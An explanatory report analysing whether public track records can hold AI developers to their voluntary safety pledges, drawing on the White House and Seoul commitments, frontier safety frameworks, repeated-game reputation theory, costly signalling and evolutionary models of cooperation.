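# Whether public track records can sustain safety commitments among AI developers

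## What a public track record is and how it could hold a developer to its word

A safety commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by an AI developer that it will, or will not, do something for the sake of safety. Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have made many such pledges, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect trained models from theft, to publish their test findings and, in some cases, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. Most of these pledges are voluntary, but the law has begun to cover a few. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published safety policy faces a fine of up to $1 million. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

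A developer usually makes a voluntary promise when the safeguard is easy to provide. Later the safeguard becomes harder to provide, perhaps because the tests need three more weeks and a rival is about to release. If no one can compel the developer to keep its promise, it will do so only if it wants the safeguard for its own sake or if breaking the promise would harm it, most obviously by damaging its reputation. A public track record is the information open to outsiders about what a developer promised and what it then did. Those outsiders ("observers" from here on) include customers, investors, staff, rivals, journalists and governments, and the hope is that they will treat a developer worse when its record is bad.

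### Five links between a pledge and its price

For a record to bind a developer, five things have to hold in sequence:

1. The pledge is clear enough that someone could break it.
2. The developer acts, and its conduct either fits the pledge or does not.
3. Some sign of that conduct reaches outsiders.
4. Observers judge from the sign whether the developer kept its word.
5. They react, and the reaction costs the developer more than it gained by breaking the pledge.

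If any step fails, the whole mechanism fails. For example, a customer who would leave a dishonest developer won't act if she never hears of the dishonesty.

One of the simplest pledges, to publish a safety report with every new model, shows how this works in practice. It goes back to the first large set of commitments, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. These were voluntary pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The eight pledges were to have people attack the companies' models in search of faults ("red-teaming"), share information about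 risks, guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the sixth pledge of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, companies commit to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety tests they ran, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The July scope covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models without ever having to publish a report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary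 AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which still leaves out smaller models and upgrades roughly level with the old one. Neither version defines "significant" or gives a deadline, so a company could argue that a report six weeks after release is good enough. A commitment to "publish a report on the day of every release" would be much more useful, because it would be much easier to tell whether a company had broken it.

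A developer that has made the stricter promise can break it by not publishing a report or by not testing honestly. The detection rate is the probability that observers receive bad news when a developer has broken a pledge. It is close to one for a failure to publish, because anyone can look for the report online. It may be close to zero for dishonest testing, because a report that leaves out an awkward result looks much like a report from a developer that found none.

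Observers can also err in the other direction. The false-alarm rate is the probability that they receive bad news when the developer has kept its pledge. Wang and colleagues, who searched hundreds of company documents, complain that companies often retire pages or bury important documentation several layers deep. An observer who misses a buried report will accuse a developer that did what it promised.

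Next, somebody has to compare the sign with the pledge. A few researchers, campaign groups and publishers of scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) do this regularly, but the developer can dispute their reading, for instance by calling the new model a preview rather than a release. Finally, observers have to react strongly enough to deter the developer. If skipping the report lets it launch early and earn an extra $20 million, and observers are certain to notice, their reaction has to cost it more than $20 million. If they notice only half the time, the reaction has to cost it more than $40 million each time they do.

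### Pledges that are harder to observe

Later commitments deal with more serious risks and are harder for outsiders to check. The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories: all seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere and IBM from the second, and seven newcomers (xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy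 a model at all. They agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

In this report, a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches them. Developers give these policies different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy appeared the same year. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

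The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. OpenAI's, for example, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each type of danger it tracks. A model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon reaches High, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place even during development. Many frameworks also contained a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally.

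A pause commitment does much worse than the safety report on the five links. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can see whether the model is released, but they can infer little from that about whether the developer followed its rule. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is not clear who makes the final decision. They conclude that the commitments are so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. Better monitoring would not fix this, because the first link fails when the commitment itself is vague.

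### What the record contains and who writes it

| Part of the record | Who writes it | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks and their change logs | The developer | What it promised, and when and why the promise changed |
| System cards, also called model cards: reports published with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with findings from outside testers | Which tests it reports, with what results |
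| Statements of compliance | The developer | How it thinks it met its pledges |
| Incident reports | The developer, or whoever suffered the harm | What went wrong after the safeguards failed |
| Leaks | Current or former staff | Conduct the developer did not choose to disclose |
| Press reports, trackers and scorecards | Journalists, campaigners and researchers | How the other parts compare with the pledge |

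Most of this material comes from the developer being judged. OpenAI (2025) issued a typical statement of compliance on 7 February 2025, describing its network of outside red-teamers and its work with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models. Such a statement can be accurate but selective. Even an independent rating may rest on the same material. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had disclosed, partly out of fairness, and accepted that this let each company control its own score. A company that had kept a pledge but told nobody scored zero, the same as one that had done nothing.

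Leaks and press investigations are outside the developer's control, but they come irregularly, depend on someone with access deciding to talk, and can be wrong. They are probably best used as an occasional check on the rest of the record.

### Kept, broken, reinterpreted or rewritten

At least four outcomes of a pledge need to be distinguished, though public argument tends to sort developers only into those that kept their word and those that did not. Suppose a developer promises to publish a report on the day of every release. It may keep the pledge by publishing on the day. It may break the pledge by releasing a model with no report. It may reinterpret the pledge, insisting that the new model is only an update and that last spring's report covers it. Or it may openly rewrite the pledge, announcing before the release that it will now publish reports only for major models and explaining why.

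In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher similarly sorts recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. She wrote it for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to company policies.

The outcomes call for different responses. A broken pledge is evidence that the developer's word is unreliable. An open rewrite is weaker evidence, since the developer has told everyone what it is doing, but the public has still lost the safeguard. If observers punish an open rewrite as heavily as a breach, they give developers a reason to conceal what they are doing. If they let every rewrite pass, a developer can escape any pledge by amending it shortly before it would constrain the developer's actions. Reinterpretation is the hardest to address through reputation, because observers may disagree about what the pledge means, and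 those who disagree are unlikely to react together.

The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons, so an open rewrite can be consistent with that pledge, but a silent edit is not. It is debatable whether that right extends to dropping the promise to halt. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks whose later versions were weaker or less specific, with no clear justification. They point out that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

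### The question in AI research

The idea that reputation might restrain AI developers is older than any of these pledges. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, starts from the reasons companies ordinarily make safe products: customers pay for safety, courts award damages and regulators intervene. It argues that each of these pressures may be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competition makes the problem worse. A company that cuts its spending on safety moves faster, which gives the rivals it leaves behind a reason to cut too. All of them can end up worse off than if none had cut.

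They set this out as a game between two companies, each of which can cooperate (develop responsibly) or defect. Let p be the probability one company assigns to the other's cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It does better to cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five things therefore favour cooperation: more trust that the other side will cooperate (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when both defect.

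Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival both cooperate, 0 if it alone cooperates, 4 if it alone defects and 1 if both defect. Defecting then beats cooperating by 1 whatever the probability p that the rival cooperates, so trust in the rival isn't enough to make cooperating the better choice. A reputational penalty of more than 1 on every defector would be enough. But observers may punish a company only when its rival behaved better, since otherwise they have no better company to turn to. A penalty of 2 then works only if p is above one half, so each company's restraint again depends on what it expects of the other.

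Askell and colleagues considered openness critical for reputation to play its "stabilizing role" in cooperation, but they did not want everything made public, because disclosure could enable misuse, violate privacy or reveal trade secrets. They also acknowledged a weakness in their model: it assumes that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. In practice, they wrote, it may be hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement, and there may be no clear line between defecting and not defecting.

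There are now three views on whether publicity can hold developers to their commitments. The first is that it works imperfectly but usefully. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their policies before the November 2023 summit, arguing that transparency can increase public trust. Stelling and colleagues think public assessment may push companies to improve where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The second view is that publicity works only when someone independent can check it. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify, but Gallagher objects that an audit achieves little if the developer wrote the standard it has to pass. The third view is that only binding law will work. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments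 from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the first pledges a valuable step that must lead to binding regulation. The White House also described them, when it announced them, as only a first step towards enforceable obligations.

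## Repeated-game theory: how well observers must see for reputation to bind

A reputational loss usually comes as years of weaker business, and a false report can inflict it on a developer that kept its word. Comparing a $20 million gain with one loss of known size leaves out both facts. Repeated-game theory, which studies parties who deal with each other again and again, combines them with the chance of detection in a single condition for reputation to bind.

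### Deriving the condition

Time is divided into periods, such as the interval between one major release and the next. In each period a developer earns v if observers trust it and a smaller amount, w, if they do not. Trust is therefore worth v − w per period, through better contracts, easier hiring and friendlier officials. A developer that quietly breaks its pledge gains an extra g once. It values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient developer.

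Observers see only news about the developer's conduct. The detection rate is p, and the false-alarm rate is q. After any bad news, observers permanently withdraw their trust.

Let D be the total amount by which a trusted developer that keeps its pledges expects to do better than a distrusted one, counting this period and all later ones. This period it is ahead by v − w. With probability 1 − q it is still trusted next period, and is then ahead by D again. So

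D = (v − w) + δ(1 − q)D, which gives D = (v − w) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

A breach brings in g today and raises the chance of losing trust from q to p. Losing trust costs D, starting next period, so the expected cost of the breach is δ(p − q)D. Keeping the pledge therefore pays if

g ≤ δ(p − q)(v − w) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Checking whether a developer would gain from a single breach is enough. If it wouldn't, it wouldn't gain from a series of breaches either, because it faces the same comparison each time.

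The right-hand side is the largest gain the developer will turn down. The table shows this gain for v − w = 1, so it is measured in units of one period's worth of trust. All the numbers in this section's examples of developers, including these, are invented.

| Case | δ | p | q | Largest gain the developer resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developer, good monitoring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
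| Most breaches go unnoticed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Frequent false alarms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Impatient developer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

With good monitoring, the patient developer won't break its commitment for a gain worth less than about five periods of trust. If observers catch only one breach in five, it will do so for a gain worth a single period. Late news of a breach weakens deterrence further, because the developer discounts later penalties more heavily.

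False alarms weaken the incentive to stay honest in two ways. They make bad news weaker evidence of cheating, which shrinks p − q from 0.85 to 0.6. They also give an honest developer less to protect, because at q = 0.3 it expects to lose its good reputation after about three periods even if it stays honest. The impatient developer faces the same observers as the patient one, but most of the penalty comes in later periods, which it hardly values. A company that may run out of money within the year could be in this position.

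If p = q, the right-hand side is zero, however valuable trust is. Observers may still punish developers harshly, but they punish honest and dishonest ones equally often, so developers gain nothing by being honest. This could happen if bad press depended on how famous a company was rather than on what it did.

The condition also shows which improvements in monitoring matter most. In the first row, perfect detection would raise the limit only from 5.3 to 5.9, while eliminating false alarms would raise it to 8.1. Observers who already catch most breaches therefore gain more from avoiding false alarms than from catching the remaining breaches. But where p is only 0.2, the limit is just 1.8 even without false alarms, and only better detection can raise it much further.

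### How a reputation gets started

The condition shows that trust can sustain itself, but not that it will arise. If observers expect every developer to break its pledges and so ignore the record, no developer gains by keeping them, and the observers turn out to be right. The reasoning also assumes there is always a next period. If everyone knows which period is the last, the developer loses nothing by breaking its pledge in that period and will do so.

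Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied this difficulty through a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one market after another. If a competitor enters, the store can fight it with price cuts and lose 1, or give way and earn 0. If the competitor stays out, the store earns more than 1. In the last market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. The competitor in the market before that can foresee this, and knows that a fight there would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so everyone enters and the store never fights. This is puzzling because, intuitively, the store should fight early entrants to deter the rest.

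Kreps and Wilson assumed instead that competitors see a small chance that the store likes fighting. This gives a store that dislikes fighting a reason to fight anyway, so that competitors mistake it for the tough kind. If a competitor would gain as much from peaceful entry as it would lose from a fight, it stays out when it thinks the chance of a tough store is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of markets left. With ten markets left, that threshold is about one in a thousand, so even a chance that small keeps competitors out until the last ten or so markets.

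Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result for a firm that always finds fighting costly, but whose competitors suspect it may be following a fixed rule. They explain that doubt matters because a competitor that is certain the firm will give way goes on believing so after any number of fights. If competitors have some doubt, they can learn from the firm's record. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when the firm is more patient and has more markets still to come.

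Both papers concern a reputation for toughness, but the argument also applies to keeping pledges. Suppose observers think there is a small chance that a developer's leaders would honour its pledges whatever the consequences. An opportunistic developer then has a reason to imitate such leaders, perhaps for a long time. Reputation can therefore work even if observers are quite cynical about developers in general.

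However, the result depends on strong assumptions. In Kreps and Wilson's model, everyone sees every past move, and one act of giving way permanently ruins the store's reputation. They accept that this makes reputation unusually powerful in their model, and remark that its power seems to grow with its fragility. A breach that nobody notices would not damage the store's reputation. The store must also be patient. If being left alone is worth twice the cost of a fight, a store that values the next market at less than a third of the present one gives way at the first challenge. Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome from such a model by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. The model is therefore better evidence that reputation can work than that it will work in a given industry.

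### When observers punish the innocent

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) drops the assumption that everyone sees everything and studies a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each member sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls both when somebody cheats and when demand is weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below that level, they all raise output for several periods and then return to cooperation.

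In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes bad luck. The firms still have to carry it out, because if low prices went unpunished, members would have a reason to cheat. Any system that relies on noisy evidence has some version of this problem. In the first row of the table, an honest developer keeps on average only 69% of the value it would get from unbroken trust. If observers withdrew trust for five periods instead of permanently, the developer would keep 84%, but the largest gain from cheating it could resist would fall from 5.3 to 2.6.

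Demanding stronger evidence may be a better solution. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010), a blog post on later work about cartels, quotes the economist David Pearce, who explains that a looser trigger with a milder punishment is generally less efficient because it distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. Suppose observers ignore rumours and react only to evidence such as internal documents that two sources confirm. The detection rate might fall to 0.6 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. If the loss of trust were permanent, a developer would still resist gains of up to 4.9, and an honest one would keep 92% of the value of trust. But evidence of this quality about AI developers rarely reaches the public.

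### Why a good record wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under imperfect monitoring a developer cannot rely on its good reputation indefinitely if it would abandon the conduct it is known for once observers knew its true motives. Kreps and Wilson's result might suggest otherwise.

Their main example translates easily. A trusted developer earns 2 per period if it keeps its pledge and 3 if it breaks it. A distrusted one earns 0 and 1. Observers want to trust it if they think it more likely than not to keep the pledge. If they see everything, a patient developer can earn 2 per period. If they see only noisy signs and have no doubt about its motives, then even a very patient developer can earn at most, in the letters used here,

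2 − q / (p − q),

provided that p is more than twice q. With p = 0.9, this is 1.94 when q is 0.05 but only 1.5 when q is 0.3. That is halfway back to the 1 it would earn with no trust at all.

If observers think the developer may be the kind that always keeps its word, a sufficiently patient developer can expect an average payoff of almost 2 per period, measured from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues show that this advantage eventually disappears.

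The reason is how observers revise their beliefs. Suppose a sincere developer always keeps its pledge and an opportunist breaks it half the time, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.05. Observers who are 60% sure that a developer is sincere drop to about 14% after one piece of bad news. Observers who are 99% sure drop only to about 91%, because they attribute the news to error. An opportunist with an excellent record can therefore cut a corner with little damage to its reputation, and will do so now and then. Over a long enough time, however, bad news becomes more frequent than a sincere developer would produce, and observers conclude that the developer is an opportunist. Under perfect monitoring this need not happen, because the first lapse would reveal the developer's type.

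The theorem gives no timescale for this, and it could take longer than the AI industry has existed. It also assumes that the developer's motives never change. Cripps and colleagues think a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty, such as a chance that the long-lived party changes type. A new chief executive or controlling investor could renew that uncertainty, giving observers a reason to look again at recent conduct instead of relying on an old record.

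### When looking good makes conduct worse

In the model in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), caring about reputation destroys all the value of the relationship, whereas in the models discussed so far it only improved conduct, even if not by enough. Their example is a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and motorists cannot tell which. They worry about a dishonest mechanic who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic who wants to look honest therefore avoids replacing engines, even in cars that need it. Motorists realise that even an honest mechanic will give them the wrong repair, and they stop coming. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024) classify this as "pandering", meaning effort of the wrong kind.

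In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine argue that the problem arises because customers are free to stay away and because anything the honest party might do to attract them could also be taken as a sign of dishonesty.

Tests for dangerous capabilities may create a similar temptation. A developer that tests a model thoroughly is likely to find more alarming results than one that tests it superficially. If journalists and customers treat an alarming system card as evidence of recklessness, a developer that cares about safety has a reason to test less or to describe its findings more vaguely. The parallel is imperfect, since developers can attract customers in many ways that do not make them look reckless. But it suggests that observers should ask how thoroughly a developer tested before they count bad results against it.

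Forgetting old news does not easily solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* revisits the mechanic example with motorists who see only a fixed number of recent periods. The problem persists if that number is large, but if it is small, motorists learn too little to change their decisions, so reputation is harmless but useless. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. In AI, this would favour observers who deal with a developer for years, such as a government testing institute or a large customer, over those who read one headline.

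### Costly signals and cheap talk

A developer that wants to be believed may try to prove its intentions in advance. Cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, does little to help. The political-science article *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the familiar problem that people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a reason to mislead.

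Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply this to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguishes four kinds by how the cost arises:

- Tying hands means making a commitment before an audience, for example a public promise to test models.
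- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later and continue, as with sustained verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can win them back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Most safety commitments are attempts by developers to tie their own hands, so they are less of an independent solution than they may appear. Breaking a public promise hurts a developer only if observers notice the breach and react, which the inequality puts in doubt. If p is close to q, the promise is cheap talk, no matter how formally the developer made it.

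Spending money up front often relies on detection too, although it looks more robust. Suppose observers will trust only developers that have built an expensive testing facility. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, trust is worth 6.9 to a developer that means to keep its pledges. One that means to break them at every release, gaining an extra 2 each time, can expect only 3.3 before observers catch it. The honest developer will therefore build a facility that costs 5, and the dishonest one won't. If p is only 0.2, however, the dishonest developer can expect 10.7 and will build it too. The expense then separates the two only if the facility costs the honest developer less for some other reason, for instance because it would have used the facility anyway.

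Some costly acts are at least visible. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one. A more recent candidate is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it judged the model's cyber capabilities too advanced for a broad release. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was giving up sales, but not how much it gave up or what it gained from the partners, so it is hard to say how strong a signal this was.

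Better signals would help a developer's competitors as well as the developer itself. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, notes that competitors also want to know that others are taking precautions, so that they don't have to cut corners to keep up. In the two-company game that Askell and colleagues described, better signals would make each company more confident that the other will cooperate.

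### How well the theory fits AI developers

The inequality is easier to satisfy when the temptation is modest and the future is long. A race to build far more capable AI may offer neither. If breaking a pledge raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by five percentage points, then g is 5. The patient developer in the table would still resist this, but only barely. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance each period that the race ends and reputation stops mattering. The developer's effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the largest gain it resists falls from 5.3 to 1.9, so it breaks the pledge.

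Sellers on the internet face a milder form of this temptation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) observed that an eBay seller could build up a reputation quickly in order to cash it in. If an AI developer behaved like Kreps and Wilson's store, it would keep its pledges until near the end of the race and break them when models are probably most dangerous. Years of kept pledges on weaker models would then be poor evidence that the developer will keep its pledges on the most dangerous ones.

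Two factors could offset this effect. The winner may still need customers, staff and the tolerance of governments, in which case the game continues after the race. The value of trust may also be growing. If v − w rises by 5% per period, the effective discount factor is 0.945 and the limit rises to 7.9. Whether these factors outweigh the effect of the race depends mostly on how developers see the prize. A developer that expects to need nobody's goodwill after winning will behave as if the last period were close.

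The theory also assumes that the pledge is fixed, but developers can amend theirs. A developer that wants to avoid a burdensome safeguard will either break the pledge or amend it, whichever loses less trust. Suppose the expected loss of trust is 5.3 units for a breach and 1 unit for an open amendment. The developer will then amend the pledge whenever it gains more than 1 unit by doing so, and better detection of breaches won't stop it. The pledge binds only if observers also penalize unjustified amendments.

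That requires observers to agree on which amendments are unjustified, and they often don't. After Anthropic changed its core safety principle in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described the company in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as dropping a "veneer of safety". But she thought its policy had focused on the wrong harms from the beginning. A developer loses little trust among observers who never trusted it or who consider the amendment sensible. If the observers who do react account for only 30% of the value of trust, the limit in the first row falls from 5.3 to 1.6. Observers may also hold different information, so a developer cannot tell what any of them thinks of it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extend their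 earlier result to such private reputations and show that these also fade.

Finally, observers have to be willing to punish. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel lose money in every price war. A customer who drops the best model on the market may lose business to competitors who keep it, an employee who resigns may forfeit shares, and a government may have no equally good supplier. Motorists who avoid a bad mechanic are protecting themselves, so their threat to leave is believable. But a company that uses a model to write software bears very little of the risk that the same model helps someone make a weapon, so it has little reason of its own to leave a developer that broke a pledge about weapons. This makes v − w small in the inequality, and if the gap is close to zero, no improvement in monitoring can make up for it.

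## Evolutionary models of AI developers, their users and the press

The developer in the repeated-game inequality weighs a gain today against years of lost trust. Evolutionary game theory does not require such foresight. It follows a population of players, each with a fixed strategy such as "always skip the safety tests". The players interact and earn payoffs. From time to time, one player compares itself with another and may copy the other's strategy, and it is more likely to do so the more the other has earned. Strategies that earn more than average therefore spread, even if nobody understands why they succeed. In most of these models, a player also occasionally tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

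Companies probably adopt some of their safety practices by copying successful rivals. A developer that sees a rival skip a three-week test and prosper may drop its own test without estimating what trust is worth. The effect of a public track record then depends on whether developers that keep their pledges earn enough for others to copy them.

### Reputation among strangers

The starting point is indirect reciprocity, in which people treat someone according to how that person has treated others. Nowak and Sigmund gave it a simple mathematical form in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). A donor can give up an amount c so that a stranger gains a larger amount b. The stranger will probably never meet the donor again to repay the favour, but other people are watching. Helping improves the donor's image, refusing damages it, and people help those whose image is good. A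 public track record relies on the same principle when a customer avoids a developer because of what it did to somebody else.

Under image scoring, however, someone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad image, so a single mistaken refusal can set off a chain of others. Later theorists fixed this with rules that also depend on the recipient's reputation, so that refusing to help a cheat doesn't harm one's own image. Eight such rules, known as the "leading eight", sustain cooperation even when people make mistakes, but only if everyone shares the same opinion of each person. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority that assigns every reputation, which the whole population then adopts.

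When observers judge for themselves, one error can spread. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates this with three people who all think well of each other. The second helps the first, but the third misreads this and decides that the second is bad. The third therefore refuses to help the second. The other two, who still think the second is good, conclude that the third is bad. One misreading has damaged two reputations, and each further interaction can add disagreements. According to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, Hilbe and colleagues found in simulations in 2018 that none of the leading eight sustained cooperation under these conditions.

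Observers of AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose one government restricts a developer because it believes the developer broke a pledge. A second government, which read the same documents but thinks the developer kept the pledge, may see the restriction as protectionism and retaliate. The first government then suffers for punishing what it believed was a breach.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki prove that a forgiving rule called Simple Standing can remain stable even when people judge reputations privately. Under this rule, helping a good person is good, refusing to help a good person is bad, and anything one does to a bad person is good. When observers err one time in ten, the rule is stable if b is three times c, but not if the two are nearly equal or if b is twenty times c. A stricter rule called Stern Judging, which also condemns people for helping bad people, does well with shared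 reputations but fails completely with private ones, because errors accumulate until each person, honest or not, is considered good by half the population.

The other remedy is to give observers a common source of reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models people who at first judge their peers independently but can choose to rely on an institution that monitors conduct and broadcasts reputations. Reliance on the institution spreads by imitation because it removes disagreements, which raises cooperation and payoffs. This works under four rules of judgement, including some that had performed poorly in earlier studies. This result suggests that a scorecard of AI developers could be useful even if it is no more accurate than its individual readers, because they would all react to the same verdict, though they would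 also share its mistakes.

### Missing information and punishment

A common source may still have little information. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compare two kinds of incomplete information and get quite different results. In the first, observers miss some actions, and a person's old reputation stands until somebody sees their next one. These gaps don't affect whether cooperation can last. If observers see only one action in five, each reputation lasts five times as long, so each observed action matters five times as much. The result holds only if players stay long enough for this to average out and everyone agrees on each player's reputation.

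In the second, reputations fade, so that people can identify a stranger as good or bad only with some probability and otherwise know nothing. Cooperation then requires

probability of identification × b > c.

If b is twice c, people must be able to identify more than half of the strangers they meet. The condition is easier to meet if people punish those they know to be bad by harming them, instead of just refusing to help. The harm is then added to b on the left-hand side, and that side must exceed both c and the cost of punishing. With b = 2, c = 1, a harm of 2 and a punishment cost of 0.5, identifying just over a quarter of strangers is enough. People must still treat strangers they can't identify as good, which Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence.

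AI developers are much more likely to publicise good conduct than bad, so neither case quite describes them. A closer match is an error that Kim and Murase take from earlier work, in which observers mistake refusing to help for helping. A report that leaves out an awkward test result causes this kind of error. If observers mistake four breaches in five for good conduct, two of the leading eight rules sustain cooperation only if b is more than five times c. Punishment helps in this case too. It does harm when observers assign bad reputations at random, because they then punish so many innocent people that everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

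### The race between developers

These models concern people in general. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply the method to companies racing to dominate some field through AI. Two developers must each complete W steps. At every step they choose between safe and unsafe play:

- Safe play costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1.
- Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s.
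- At each step the two share an income b in proportion to their speeds.
- Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and they split it if they tie.
- A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.
- At each step observers may find out that a developer is playing unsafe, in which case it earns no income for that step.

In a short race the prize dwarfs the income along the way, and two simple conditions determine the outcome. Two safe developers finish together after W steps, so each earns B/2W per step. Two unsafe ones finish s times faster, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. Both are therefore better off playing safe if

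r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play needs more than this to spread. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, worth sB/W per step, and leaves the safe one nothing. In a population divided equally between the two strategies, safe play earns more only if

r > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast as safe play, developers do better as a group by playing unsafe if the disaster risk is below 33%. Safe play spreads on its own if the risk is above 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

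Exposure hardly matters in a short race. In the main example, the race has 100 steps, the developers share an income of 4 at each step, and the prize is 10,000, which averages 100 per step. A developer that is found out loses at most its share of the 4 for that step. The outcome stays the same even if it also loses its income at all later steps.

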